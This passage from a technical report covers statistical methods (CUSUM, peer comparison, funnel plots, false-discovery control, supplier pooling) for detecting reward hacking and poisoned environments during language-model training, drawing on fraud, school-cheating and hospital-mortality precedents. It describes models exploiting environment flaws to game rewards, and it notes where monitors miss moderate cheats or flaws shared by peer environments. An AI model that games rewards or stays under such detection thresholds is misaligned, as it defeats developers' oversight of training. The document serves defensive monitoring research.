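The same thing happens without retiring any tasks when the software gives hard tasks more rollouts. If one easy and one hard task from this environment get 32 rollouts each, the expected pass rate over all 64 rollouts is 40%. If the software switches to 8 rollouts for the easy task and 56 for the hard one, the expected pass rate drops to 17.5%. Averaging the two tasks' own pass rates still gives an expected 40%, but the standard deviation of that average rises from 4.8 to 8.3 percentage points because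 the easy task now has so few rollouts. A monitor that uses this average therefore needs a different threshold whenever the allocation changes.

Having the model attempt a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals, regardless of difficulty, would avoid the adjustment. But it would use some rollouts on tasks from which the model learns little, and miss any flaw that affects only the other tasks.

New versions of an environment cause real changes in the reward, often for good reasons. In the OpenSWE tasks that General Reasoning audited, most of the reward came from sessions that had downloaded the repository or the fix. Blocking those downloads would make the curve fall sharply, at least until the model learned to solve more tasks. Fixing a test that rejects correct answers would make the curve rise.

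Restarting the monitor whenever a new version of the environment arrives is the simplest response, but if an update introduces a flaw, the resulting jump in reward becomes part of the new baseline. A safer check is to run the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same saved copy of the model. The model doesn't learn between the two measurements, so learning can't explain a difference in reward. With 400 independent rollouts of each version, pass rates of 30% and 40% differ by about three standard deviations. This check finds only flaws that the model already exploits.

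### Tests on language models

Researchers have used change-point methods on language models, but for other purposes. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM and a related method to training checkpoints to find when a model began to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for where in a single output the model starts making things up. Each token there carries an estimated 3.5 nats, so Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about four tokens at an average run length of a million. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses CUSUM to find text that an attacker has added to a prompt to manipulate the model.

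*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed models this way, with alarms for shifts in accuracy or refusal rate, but reports no experiment. It also points to work on control charts for groups of AI agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or drift.

Outside language models, *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors rewards during learning to detect changes that make an agent's past experience unreliable. This is a different problem from deciding whether the agent is cheating.

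Wang and colleagues did not include CUSUM in their comparison of detectors, although it would have been a natural candidate. The runs by Deng and colleagues would allow a larger test, with over 75,000 training steps and 19.3 million rollouts. If they release the records as planned, anyone could run CUSUM on the rewards and measure how long after the onset it raises an alarm. Measuring false alarms would also require runs in which the model learns just as much from environments without a flaw.

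## Comparing environments with their peers: methods and results from fraud detection

A forecast for one environment fails when the model's general ability improves faster than expected. Comparing the environment with similar ones can correct the forecast, because a general improvement should raise their pass rates too. Banks, hospital regulators and a school district have made such comparisons, and in some cases people later checked whether the flagged doctors, hospitals or classrooms had a problem. Nobody appears to have published such a check for training environments, so the results below come from other fields and the examples with environments are calculations.

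### Peer group analysis

Bolton and Hand developed peer group analysis to detect payment card fraud. More traditional methods build a separate profile of each account, but a bank can't flag everyone who spends more than usual, because most customers do so in December. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, Weston, Hand and colleagues compare each account with others that have behaved similarly in the past, assuming that they will continue to behave similarly. If the account then departs strongly from the others, the bank flags it as possible fraud.

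For training environments, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Over an early stretch of training, measure how closely every other environment's reward curve followed the target's, for instance by adding up the squared differences.
2. Keep the closest ones as the peer group.
3. In a later window, use the peers' average pass rate as the prediction for the target.
4. Score the departure:

score = (target's pass rate − peers' mean) / peers' standard deviation

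If the model learns a skill that all these environments require, the prediction rises with the target and the score stays near zero. The developer should choose the peers before the window being tested. Otherwise, if the model has begun to cheat in an environment, the procedure would match that environment with others whose curves have also jumped.

Small peer groups make the score unreliable because the standard deviation is estimated from only a few pass rates. With nine peers and normally distributed pass rates, a three-standard-deviation rule flags about 2% of sound environments, compared with 0.3% when the standard deviation is known.

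### A worked example with ten environments

Suppose ten bug-fixing environments all started with pass rates of about 20%. After 100 training steps, the developer measures the pass rates again, using far more rollouts in some environments than in others. In one of them, environment G, the model has found a way to cheat.

| Environment | Rollouts | Pass rate | z, uncorrected | z, multiplicative correction | z, additive correction |
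|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,400 | 27% | −8.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 |
| B | 6,400 | 34% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1,600 | 25% | −6.2 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| D | 1,600 | 31% | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| E | 1,600 | 36% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| F | 400 | 29% | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| G | 400 | 60% | 11.4 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| H | 400 | 33% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| I | 100 | 22% | −2.3 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| J | 100 | 40% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

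For pass rates alone, the mean is 33.7% and the standard deviation is 10.7 points, so G is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A three-standard-deviation rule could never flag anything here, because in a group of ten no value can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean. Peer group analysis avoids this limit by leaving the target out of the mean and standard deviation. The other nine have a mean of 30.8% and a standard deviation of 5.7 points, which gives G a score of 5.2.

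The robust z-score keeps all ten environments but uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD):

robust z = (pass rate − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the data are normal. Here the median is 32% and the MAD is 4.5 points, so G scores 4.2 and every other environment scores between -1.5 and 1.5. The formula fails if more than half the environments have the same pass rate, as they might early in a run when most are at 0%, because the MAD is then zero.

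Neither score takes account of the number of rollouts. A funnel plot does. It shows each environment's pass rate against its number of rollouts n, with limits around a central rate p₀:

limits = p₀ ± 3 √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

With p₀ at 32%, the limits are 18% and 46% for an environment with 100 rollouts, and 30.3% and 33.7% for one with 6,400. The limits therefore form a funnel that widens as the number of rollouts falls. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, who used such plots to compare English hospitals, usually put proportions on the arcsine scale first:

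z = 2√n × (arcsin √p − arcsin √p₀)

This is the uncorrected z in the table. Five of the ten environments lie beyond three standard deviations, although the model is cheating in only one. The others differ because their tasks are not equally hard, and with thousands of rollouts even a difference of two percentage points is statistically significant.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues offer two corrections for this overdispersion. Both begin by replacing the most extreme z-scores at each end with less extreme ones (winsorising), so that outliers don't inflate the estimate of normal variation. In a group of ten, this means replacing the highest and lowest z-scores with the second highest and second lowest. The multiplicative correction then divides every original z-score by √φ, where φ is the average of the squared winsorised scores. Here φ is 12.2, so every z-score shrinks by a factor of 3.5.

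The additive correction assumes that sound environments have slightly different true pass rates, spread around p₀ with a standard deviation of τ on the arcsine scale. With I environments and weights w = 4n, the estimate is

τ² = (sum of squared winsorised z − (I − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

adjusted z = (arcsin √p − arcsin √p₀) / √(1/(4n) + τ²)

In the example τ is 0.045, or about four percentage points near a pass rate of 32%. Both corrections now flag only G.

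The two corrections would give different results in other cases. An environment with 100 rollouts could reach 81% before the rule flagged it under the multiplicative correction, but only 52% under the additive one. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive version. It usually fits hospital data better because large hospitals still differ from one another however many patients they treat. Training environments probably need elements of both corrections, since repeated attempts at one task multiply the sampling variance and legitimate differences in difficulty add to it.

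The corrections reduce sensitivity. With the additive limits, G could reach 47% without being flagged, so a cheat that raised it from 32% to 45% would be missed. Any real defects that winsorising did not remove also inflate the estimate of τ, so the limits widen if several environments are faulty.

The correction can also leave many outliers in real data. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to a free software package, compares how long patients stayed in 54 Arizona hospitals in 1991. The uncorrected plot has 25 outliers, and a plot corrected with a variant of the additive method still has nine. The guide advises checking those nine for data errors and missing variables before suspecting poor care.

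### Several features of a curve at once

Besides the latest pass rate, a developer might record a reward curve's steepest rise, its starting level and the change in response length. A combination of these values can be odd even if each one is normal. Suppose that responses usually get longer when the pass rate climbs quickly, and get shorter in some environments where it stays flat. An environment with a fast climb and shrinking responses then stands out only when the developer looks at both features together.

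An isolation forest finds such points by cutting the data at random thresholds on randomly chosen features until each point is alone. It repeats this many times, and unusual points need fewer cuts. If it uses only the pass rates in the table, the first cut has a 53% chance of falling between 40% and 60%, which isolates G immediately. Environment D has neighbours on both sides, so it always needs at least two cuts.

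Local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around a point and around its nearest neighbours:

local outlier factor ≈ average density around the neighbours / density around the point

A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher one means the point is more isolated than its neighbours. This helps when learning speeds vary more in some task families than in others. A five-point departure may be large among mathematics environments where models all learn at nearly the same speed, but trivial among computer-use environments where speeds differ more.

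Neither algorithm accounts for how many rollouts each number is based on, so environments with few rollouts will tend to look odd unless the developer first converts the features to z-scores. The algorithms' scores are also harder to explain to whoever reviews the flag, since they don't directly show which feature was unusual.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

The closest precedent for judging a jump in scores comes from schools. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for teachers or administrators who had raised their pupils' scores by altering answer sheets or giving away answers. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes. Changing a pupil's answers does not teach the pupil anything, so a gain due to cheating should disappear the next year. They ranked each class's average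 gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 to 1, and calculated

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If a good teacher produces the same gain and the pupils rank at 0.60 the following year, the score is 1.06.

For their second kind of evidence, Jacob and Levitt looked in each class's answers for identical blocks, unusually high correlation between pupils, a few questions where that correlation was much higher than on the rest, and pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The share of classes with large score fluctuations hardly rose as answers became more suspicious over most of the range, but it rose steeply among the most suspicious classes. They attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes cheated on at least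 one test each year, depending on the cutoffs.

They also tested their method on real classes whose answers they had altered. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method caught 4% of cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught less than 60%. Test scores fluctuate so much that moderate cheating did not make a class with otherwise poor gains stand out. False alarms were rare. When they simulated a good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class, the method flagged the class only 2% of the time.

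In spring 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt check their predictions. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff retested 117 classes with a different version of the test a few weeks after the first. The classes were chosen by their current gain and answer patterns, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. A typical pupil's score rises by about 15 units a year.

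| Group | Classes | Reading: first gain | Reading: change on retest | Maths: first gain | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random choice (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

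The remaining four classes were there because of anonymous tips, and their reading scores fell by 6.8.

In maths, the suspected cheats and the apparently good teachers had almost the same first gain, 30.0 against 28.8. A rule based on the size of the gain would have treated them alike, but the answer patterns distinguished them. A reward curve shows only the gain, so the nearest equivalent of the answer patterns has to come from the rollouts, for example many identical final answers or the same unusual command.

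However, one of the patterns could be calculated from pass rates. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best single predictor of a fall on the retest. Classes in the top 1% on this measure lost about 10 points more than others, compared with about 3 points for blocks of identical answers. A developer could rank each environment's tasks by how often other models solve them, then look for environments where the model being trained passes hard tasks and fails easy ones. Whether this works for reward hacking is untested.

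The retest also has a direct counterpart, which is to run the same saved model on a repaired copy of the environment or with an independent grader. In Chicago, the control groups made the retest convincing. If scores had fallen because pupils tried less hard the second time, the randomly chosen classes and the good teachers' classes should have lost as much as the suspected classes did. The district investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, officials fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

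These classes were among the most suspicious of nearly 7,000, and the budget was too small to retest all the equally suspicious ones. The retests are therefore good evidence that extreme flags were usually right, but they provide little evidence about moderate ones.

### Doctors and hospitals with high death rates

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998. The public inquiry into his crimes asked whether statistics could have exposed him earlier. *Following Shipman* (2003) describes a pilot that applied CUSUM charts to the annual deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999, with a correction for overdispersion. The alarm threshold was meant to detect a two-standard-deviation rise in a doctor's death rate 97% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

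Thirty-three doctors crossed the threshold, including Shipman, who was not the most extreme. Poor data and patients who lived in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the other cases.

A stricter threshold, set for a rise of four standard deviations, flagged only Shipman and 11 other doctors. Five of the 11 worked in West Sussex, and *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined a single year for each of them. After adjustment for age and sex, these doctors' patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local rate, so the alarms had correctly detected high death rates. But 37% of the deaths had occurred in private hospitals and nursing homes, compared with 22% across West Sussex, and doctors with a larger share of such deaths tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.95, though with only five doctors).

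Two experienced doctors then read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. In 114 cases, at least one doctor would have signed the death certificate. In the other 39, the notes had too little information to decide. The doctors knew whom they were investigating, and the work was slow and expensive. Billett and colleagues also point out that the nursing homes do not fully explain the results, since nobody knew what death rate to expect in them.

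The pilot compared the five doctors with the wrong peers. Doctors who look after several nursing homes should be compared with each other, but the patient register did not record which patients lived in a nursing home. The pilot also adjusted for age in only three broad bands, with everyone over 75 in the same band. An environment with unusually easy tasks could trigger the same kind of false alarm, and "the tasks are easy" would be a similarly incomplete explanation unless someone had measured how easy they were.

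An innocent explanation for an outlier can also be wrong. In data from the third quarter of 2006, Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the death rate at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, was outside the funnel limits after the additive correction but not after the multiplicative one. From mid-2007 the trust repeatedly set off alarms in two monitoring systems, and each time it blamed errors in how it coded its data. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures.

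Most alerts had less dramatic outcomes. Of 85 mortality alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator followed up 42 with the hospitals after an internal check. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan.

The regulator also tested its screening more fairly by inspecting some trusts at random. Each year it combined z-scores from many sources with the trusts' own declarations and a subjective rating of data quality, then inspected the 10% of trusts that looked most at risk. In 2006 inspectors overturned 26% of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group. Screening doubled the share of checked declarations that were overturned, but problems were still common among the trusts it had not flagged.

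### Choosing peers for an environment

Task family is the first criterion for choosing an environment's peers, since one new skill can help a whole family at about the same time. Starting pass rate also matters, because waits before a take-off may follow a power law, with the longest waits for the hardest tasks. So does episode length, the number of steps in a rollout, because long tasks tend to take off later than short ones.

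Matching environments exactly on task family, starting pass rate and episode length soon leaves too few peers. If a run has 1,000 environments in ten task families, and the developer divides each family into five bands of starting pass rate and four of episode length, the average group holds five environments. A regression that predicts learning from all three features would use the data more efficiently, much as hospital statistics adjust death rates for age instead of comparing only patients of the same age.

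Matching on the starting pass rate can also hide an environment that gives away points from the first step. Its pass rate starts high, so its peers will be environments whose tasks really are easy. Comparing it with all environments in the same family would make the high start visible.

Comparing environments with their peers can fail when the peers share a flaw. Suppose that A and B in the worked example had the same flaw as G and had also reached 60%. All three would have a robust z-score of 2.3, below the threshold, even though the other seven of the ten environments are sound. If nine of the ten had the flaw, the test would flag only the sound one, for learning too slowly. A shared flaw is most likely when all the peers come from one supplier, so a developer should draw peers from several. Similarly, Jacob and Levitt were able to find signs of centrally organised cheating in at least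 two schools because they had ranked each class against the whole city.

An environment with no peers presents the opposite difficulty. General Reasoning's task of building a WebAssembly interpreter may have been the only one of its kind in the run. Peer group analysis would still pick out the closest curves, but a resemblance over the first 200 steps would be no reason to expect it to continue, and local outlier factor might flag the environment just for being different. The developer could compare the environment with its own history in earlier runs, if there are any. English hospital inspectors faced the same problem with standards for which they had little or no data, and their random inspections gave those standards at least some chance of being checked. Reading rollouts from a random sample of environments, flagged or not, would give training tasks without peers the same chance.

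## Watching thousands of environments: false alarms and pooling by supplier

Once each environment has a score, the laboratory has to decide what score should trigger a review. A threshold that works well for one environment can raise hundreds of false alarms across thousands of environments. Nobody appears to have published false-alarm counts for a statistical monitor of training environments, so the evidence here comes from simulations and from data on genes, schools and clinics. The examples with environments are calculations.

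### How many flags are correct

Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 environments, of which 500 are defective. Its test flags 80% of the defective environments and 5% of the sound ones, which makes 400 correct flags and 225 false ones. The precision is therefore 64%, so a reviewer who opens a flagged environment will usually find a defect.

If the only bad environments are five that someone has poisoned, the same test flags four of them along with about 250 sound ones, a precision of 1.6%. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags even though over 10% of its environments had problems. If the 500 environments with ordinary defects are also present, the test flags about 629 environments, including the four poisoned ones, and most of the flagged environments have problems worth fixing.

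A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad environments. If scores follow a normal distribution, 80% recall with 5% false alarms implies that bad environments score on average about 2.5 standard deviations higher than sound ones. To cut the false flags from 250 to four, the laboratory would have to raise its threshold from 1.6 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average for sound environments. Recall would fall to 25%, so the test would catch only about one of the five poisoned environments.

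### Limiting the share of false flags

Statisticians usually state such rules in terms of p-values. An environment's p-value is the chance that a sound environment would score at least as high. The strictest common standard limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false flag among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the limit by the number of tests to get a threshold for each p-value. With 5,000 environments and a 5% limit, it flags only environments with p-values below 0.00001.

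The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged environments that are in fact sound. For m environments and a target rate α, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest a limit of α × i/m.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that environment and every environment above it in the list.

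Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, a textbook, sets an exercise with five p-values and a target of 5%. Treated as environments, they give this list:

| Environment | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.015 | 0.01 | Yes |
| C | 0.025 | 0.02 | Yes |
| D | 0.030 | 0.03 | Yes |
| A | 0.200 | 0.04 | No |
| E | 0.720 | 0.05 | No |

The p-values for B and C are above their limits, but the procedure flags both environments because D meets its limit. If all five environments were sound, we would expect 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 p-values at or below 0.03. There are three, so the estimated share of false flags is 0.15/3, or 5%. Bonferroni applies a limit of 0.01 to every environment and flags none. In Hemerik's analysis of 279 p-values from property sales, Benjamini-Hochberg flagged 58, while Holm's method, a more powerful version of Bonferroni, flagged 36.

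For the 5,000 environments with 500 defects, the rules compare as follows if the scores are independent:

| Rule | Threshold in standard deviations | Defective environments flagged | Sound environments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms per test | 1.6 | 400 | 225 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% target | 2.6 | 234 | 23 |
| Bonferroni, 5% limit | 4.3 | 19 | 0.05 |

Benjamini-Hochberg lowers its threshold when there are many high scores, so it flags environments more readily when defects are common than when they are rare. If the five poisoned environments were the only defective ones, it would miss all five about three times in four. The 10% target limits the average share of flags that are false, counting a run without flags as zero. If every environment is sound, any flag is false, so the target means only that the procedure flags nothing at least 90% of the time.

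### Correlated scores

All the environments train the same model, so their scores can rise and fall together. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps its guarantee under some forms of positive dependence. According to *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026), the guarantee holds for tests for rises only, provided the scores are normally distributed and no sound environment's score is negatively correlated with any other score. Peer comparisons can break this last condition, because a rise in one environment lowers the scores of the environments it is compared with.

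For tests that look for both rises and falls, statisticians had believed for about twenty years that the guarantee held for normal scores with any correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found. In it, a target of 1% produces a false discovery rate above 1.04%. That excess is small, but the proven limits are much looser. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, derived one that doesn't grow with the number of tests:

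false discovery rate ≤ u × (1 + ln(1/u)), where u = 2.718 × share of sound environments × target

With a target of 10% and 90% of environments sound, this guarantees only that the rate is below 59%.

A laboratory that wants a guarantee under any dependence can divide its target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.1 for m = 5,000 environments. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that this correction typically greatly reduces power. In the example with 500 defects, it would reduce the number found from 234 to about 63.

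A laboratory has to act on a single training run, so how much the share of false discoveries varies between runs may matter more than its average. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests with a typical correlation of 0.1. The average share of false discoveries hardly changed, but the share in a single data set had a standard deviation of about 60% of that average. If the average is 9%, the share will be 4% or 14% in many runs.

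Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, found that the width of the middle of the histogram of scores helps indicate whether a run has more or fewer false alarms than its target. He simulated 3,000 correlated scores, 300 of them real effects, a thousand times, with a target of 10% false alarms among the flagged scores. The actual share averaged 9.1% overall, but it averaged 3% in the 5% of simulations where the middle of the histogram was narrowest and 29% in the 5% where it was widest. A laboratory can measure that width without knowing which environments are defective.

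### Checking at every step

Repeating a test during training creates more chances for a false alarm. If a laboratory checks each environment 20 times, and the checks are independent with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will flag 64% of its sound environments at least once. Rerunning Benjamini-Hochberg at each check doesn't solve this, because its guarantee applies to a time fixed in advance, and people tend to act when an alarm appears.

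Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that the conflict is unavoidable for any detector with a finite average run length. Such a detector will eventually raise an alarm even if no environment ever changes. In that case, if the laboratory checks the flags when the alarm is raised, every flag is false and the false discovery rate is 100%, however long the alarm took.

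They therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. Their procedure, e-d-BH, runs an e-detector on each environment. For K environments, a planned run of H steps and a target rate q, it flags the r environments with the highest scores, where r is the largest number for which

r-th highest score ≥ K × H / (q × r)

With 5,000 environments, 1,000 steps and a target of 10%, an environment's score must reach 50 million for it to be flagged alone, but 100 environments can be flagged together if each scores at least 500,000. A large change can reach these thresholds quickly because evidence multiplies from step to step. If an environment's pass rate goes from 30% to 50%, with 64 independent rollouts per step and a known baseline, the score passes 50 million after about three steps. If the pass rate rises only to 32%, this takes nearly 300 steps.

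Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the procedure on 100 simulated streams over 400 steps. Some streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101.

| Method | Any false alarm when nothing changes | Steps to find 80% of 10 changes | Steps to find 80% of 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| One strict threshold for all streams | 3% | 104 | 112 |
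| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |

In a related simulation, repeating the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at every step on p-values from CUSUM scores raised a false alarm in 91% of the runs without changes.

The guarantee covers the set of streams flagged at the time of the report. A laboratory that removes flagged environments and continues would accumulate errors that the theory doesn't yet cover. Honest learning above the assumed baseline will still cause false alarms.

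### Learning the normal spread from the data

A p-value is accurate only if the laboratory knows how widely scores vary among sound environments. Among 4,500 sound environments, a z-score threshold of 3 should produce about six false alarms. If overdispersion raises the standard deviation of the z-scores from 1 to 1.5, the same threshold will produce about 100.

Efron found this wider spread in data on 3,748 California high schools, where each score compared the mathematics pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students. Eight times as many schools looked significant with the theoretical spread as with the spread estimated from the data, and he considered the longer list completely untrustworthy.

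His remedy, the empirical null, assumes that most scores near the middle of the histogram come from normal cases. He fits a normal curve to the middle and uses its mean and standard deviation in place of 0 and 1. The fitted curve also gives the probability that a case with a particular score is normal:

local false discovery rate = expected number of normal cases near that score / observed number of cases near that score

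For example, in a study of 6,033 genes and prostate cancer, 17 genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3, a range where we would expect about 2.7 unaffected genes. So about 16% of the 17 are probably false discoveries. Efron reports cases where this rate is at most 20%, because he thinks much higher rates would waste investigators' time.

The choice of null distribution can change the conclusion. In a breast cancer study, Benjamini-Hochberg found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical one. In an HIV study, where the scores were less spread out than theory predicted, switching to the empirical null raised the number of genes found from 22 to 180.

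For training environments, the empirical null would account for unmeasured differences in difficulty, but it would also treat a flaw as normal if the flaw were common enough to shape the middle of the histogram. Efron assumes that at most 10% of cases are abnormal, and Anthropic flagged a larger share than that. Estimating the null also makes estimates of the local false discovery rate two to three times less precise near the 20% cutoff.

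*Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) drops Efron's assumption that the null distribution is normal but still requires it to be symmetric. Learning times with a power-law tail would violate both assumptions, even on a logarithmic scale.

Environments with very different numbers of rollouts need different null distributions. If sound environments have pass rates around 32% that differ by a standard deviation of four points, their z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 with 100 rollouts each and 6.9 with 6,400. *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem with patient deaths at over 6,000 American dialysis facilities. It fits an empirical null to groups of facilities of similar size and smooths the results across sizes. In *Composite Scores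 for Transplant Center Evaluation* (2022), an empirical null adjusted for each centre flagged fewer centres than the standard method, and those it flagged differed more from the norm in ways that mattered clinically.

### Adding up a supplier's environments

A careless supplier may produce many environments that are each slightly too easy to exploit. If 40 environments have z-scores averaging 0.5, none may be suspicious alone, but the laboratory can combine them. For k environments whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other,

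combined z = sum of the z-scores / √(k × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

If the errors are independent, the combined z is 20/6.3, or 3.2, which is strong evidence of a shared shift. A correlation of only 0.1 lowers it to 20/14, or 1.4, which is weak evidence. Adding environments would barely raise it, because the combined z can't exceed 1.6 at that correlation. Some correlation is likely even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, because its environments may share a template or require the same skill.

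In a real genetics example from Efron, a set of 15 related genes had an average z-score of 0.84. The p-value was 0.002 when he compared the set with random sets of 15 genes, but 0.048 when he shuffled the patients instead, which preserved the correlations between genes. Shuffling supplier names among environments, like drawing random genes, would ignore correlations and make suppliers look more suspicious than they should. Pooling was still worthwhile in that study, because Benjamini-Hochberg found only one individual gene, while the analysis of sets found seven or eight sets.

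A hierarchical model estimates how much suppliers normally differ and uses this to judge each one. It multiplies a supplier's average departure from the overall mean by

weight = variance between suppliers / (variance between suppliers + variance within a supplier / k)

This is shrinkage, which pulls estimates based on little data towards the overall mean. If the standard deviation is 0.3 between suppliers and 1 between environments from the same supplier, a supplier with 40 environments has a weight of 0.78 and one with two environments has a weight of 0.15. An average departure of 0.5 becomes 0.39 for the large supplier and 0.08 for the small one.

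Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but Xia and colleagues object that it makes them less accurate for extreme providers, the ones a monitor is meant to find. With a weight of 0.8, a supplier whose true departure is 3 gets an average estimate of 2.4. When most differences are outside the providers' control, they prefer to divide the unshrunken estimate by a standard deviation that includes those differences, much like the additive correction for overdispersion. The large supplier's departure of 0.5 then has a z-score of 1.5. This is close to the earlier result with correlated errors because a supplier effect is itself an error that all the supplier's environments share.

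### One very bad environment or many slightly bad ones

Averaging a supplier's scores works poorly when one environment is poisoned and the other 39 are ordinary. If the poisoned environment has a z-score of 4 and the others average zero, the combined z is only 0.6. The laboratory can instead take the highest score and correct its p-value for having looked at 40 environments, which gives 0.0013, still strong evidence. But if the laboratory monitors 5,000 environments, 40 from each of 125 suppliers, correcting for all of them raises the p-value to 0.16, so the poisoned environment stands out only if the laboratory already had a reason to examine that supplier.

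Higher criticism is a test for cases in between, where a few environments are moderately bad. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, extend the comparison to every significance level. For N tests, where p is the i-th smallest p-value, they calculate

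√N × (i/N − p) / √(p × (1 − p))

and take the largest value over the smaller half of the p-values. A high value means that the list has too many small p-values somewhere, even if no single one is convincing.

The three tests favour different patterns. In this calculation, the scores of the ordinary environments are evenly spread around zero:

| A supplier's 40 environments | Combined z | Corrected p-value of the highest score | Higher criticism |
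|---|---|---|---|
| All shifted by 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| Four with a z-score of 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| One with a z-score of 4 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 28 |

In simulations by Donoho and Jin, the 5% cutoff for higher criticism was about 4.8 and hardly changed between 1,000 and 125,000 tests. A set of 40 tests would need its own simulation. Only higher criticism detects the four moderately bad environments. If the scores were independent, about one supplier in 9,000 would have at least four of 40 scores that high by chance.

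A laboratory that doesn't know which pattern to expect could run all three tests and correct for running three. But higher criticism assumes that scores are uncorrelated, so a skill that affects only a few of the supplier's environments could produce the same result as a flaw. It also shows only that something in the set is wrong, not which environments are responsible.

### Reviewer time and fairness to suppliers

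The number of false flags a laboratory should accept depends on how long a review takes. In the example with 500 defects, switching from Benjamini-Hochberg to the 5% rule finds 166 more defects but requires 368 more reviews. At an hour per review, that is 2.2 hours per additional defect, which seems worthwhile if a defect can teach the model to cheat. If the only bad environments are the five poisoned ones, the 5% rule requires about 64 hours of review for each one it finds. This might still be worthwhile, but only if reviewers remain careful through dozens of false alarms in a row.

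A supplier's record can help reviewers decide which flags to check first. Efron shows how to adjust the local false discovery rate when some cases were more suspicious from the start. Suppose a score implies a 40% chance that an environment is sound, given that 90% of all environments are. If only half of its supplier's earlier environments were sound, using that rate instead lowers the chance to 7%. With this adjustment, the same score can trigger a review for one supplier and not for another. The adjustment also compounds past mistakes if the supplier's record consists of flags that nobody checked.

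Suppliers with few environments are hard to judge. With the variances used above, a three-standard-deviation rule flags a supplier with 40 environments when its average departure reaches 1.0, but flags a supplier with two only when it reaches 2.3. A small supplier can therefore deliver consistently poor work without being flagged. Ignoring the normal differences between suppliers, on the other hand, is unfair to large ones. Xia and colleagues found that standard methods flag large providers disproportionately, even for differences too small to matter.

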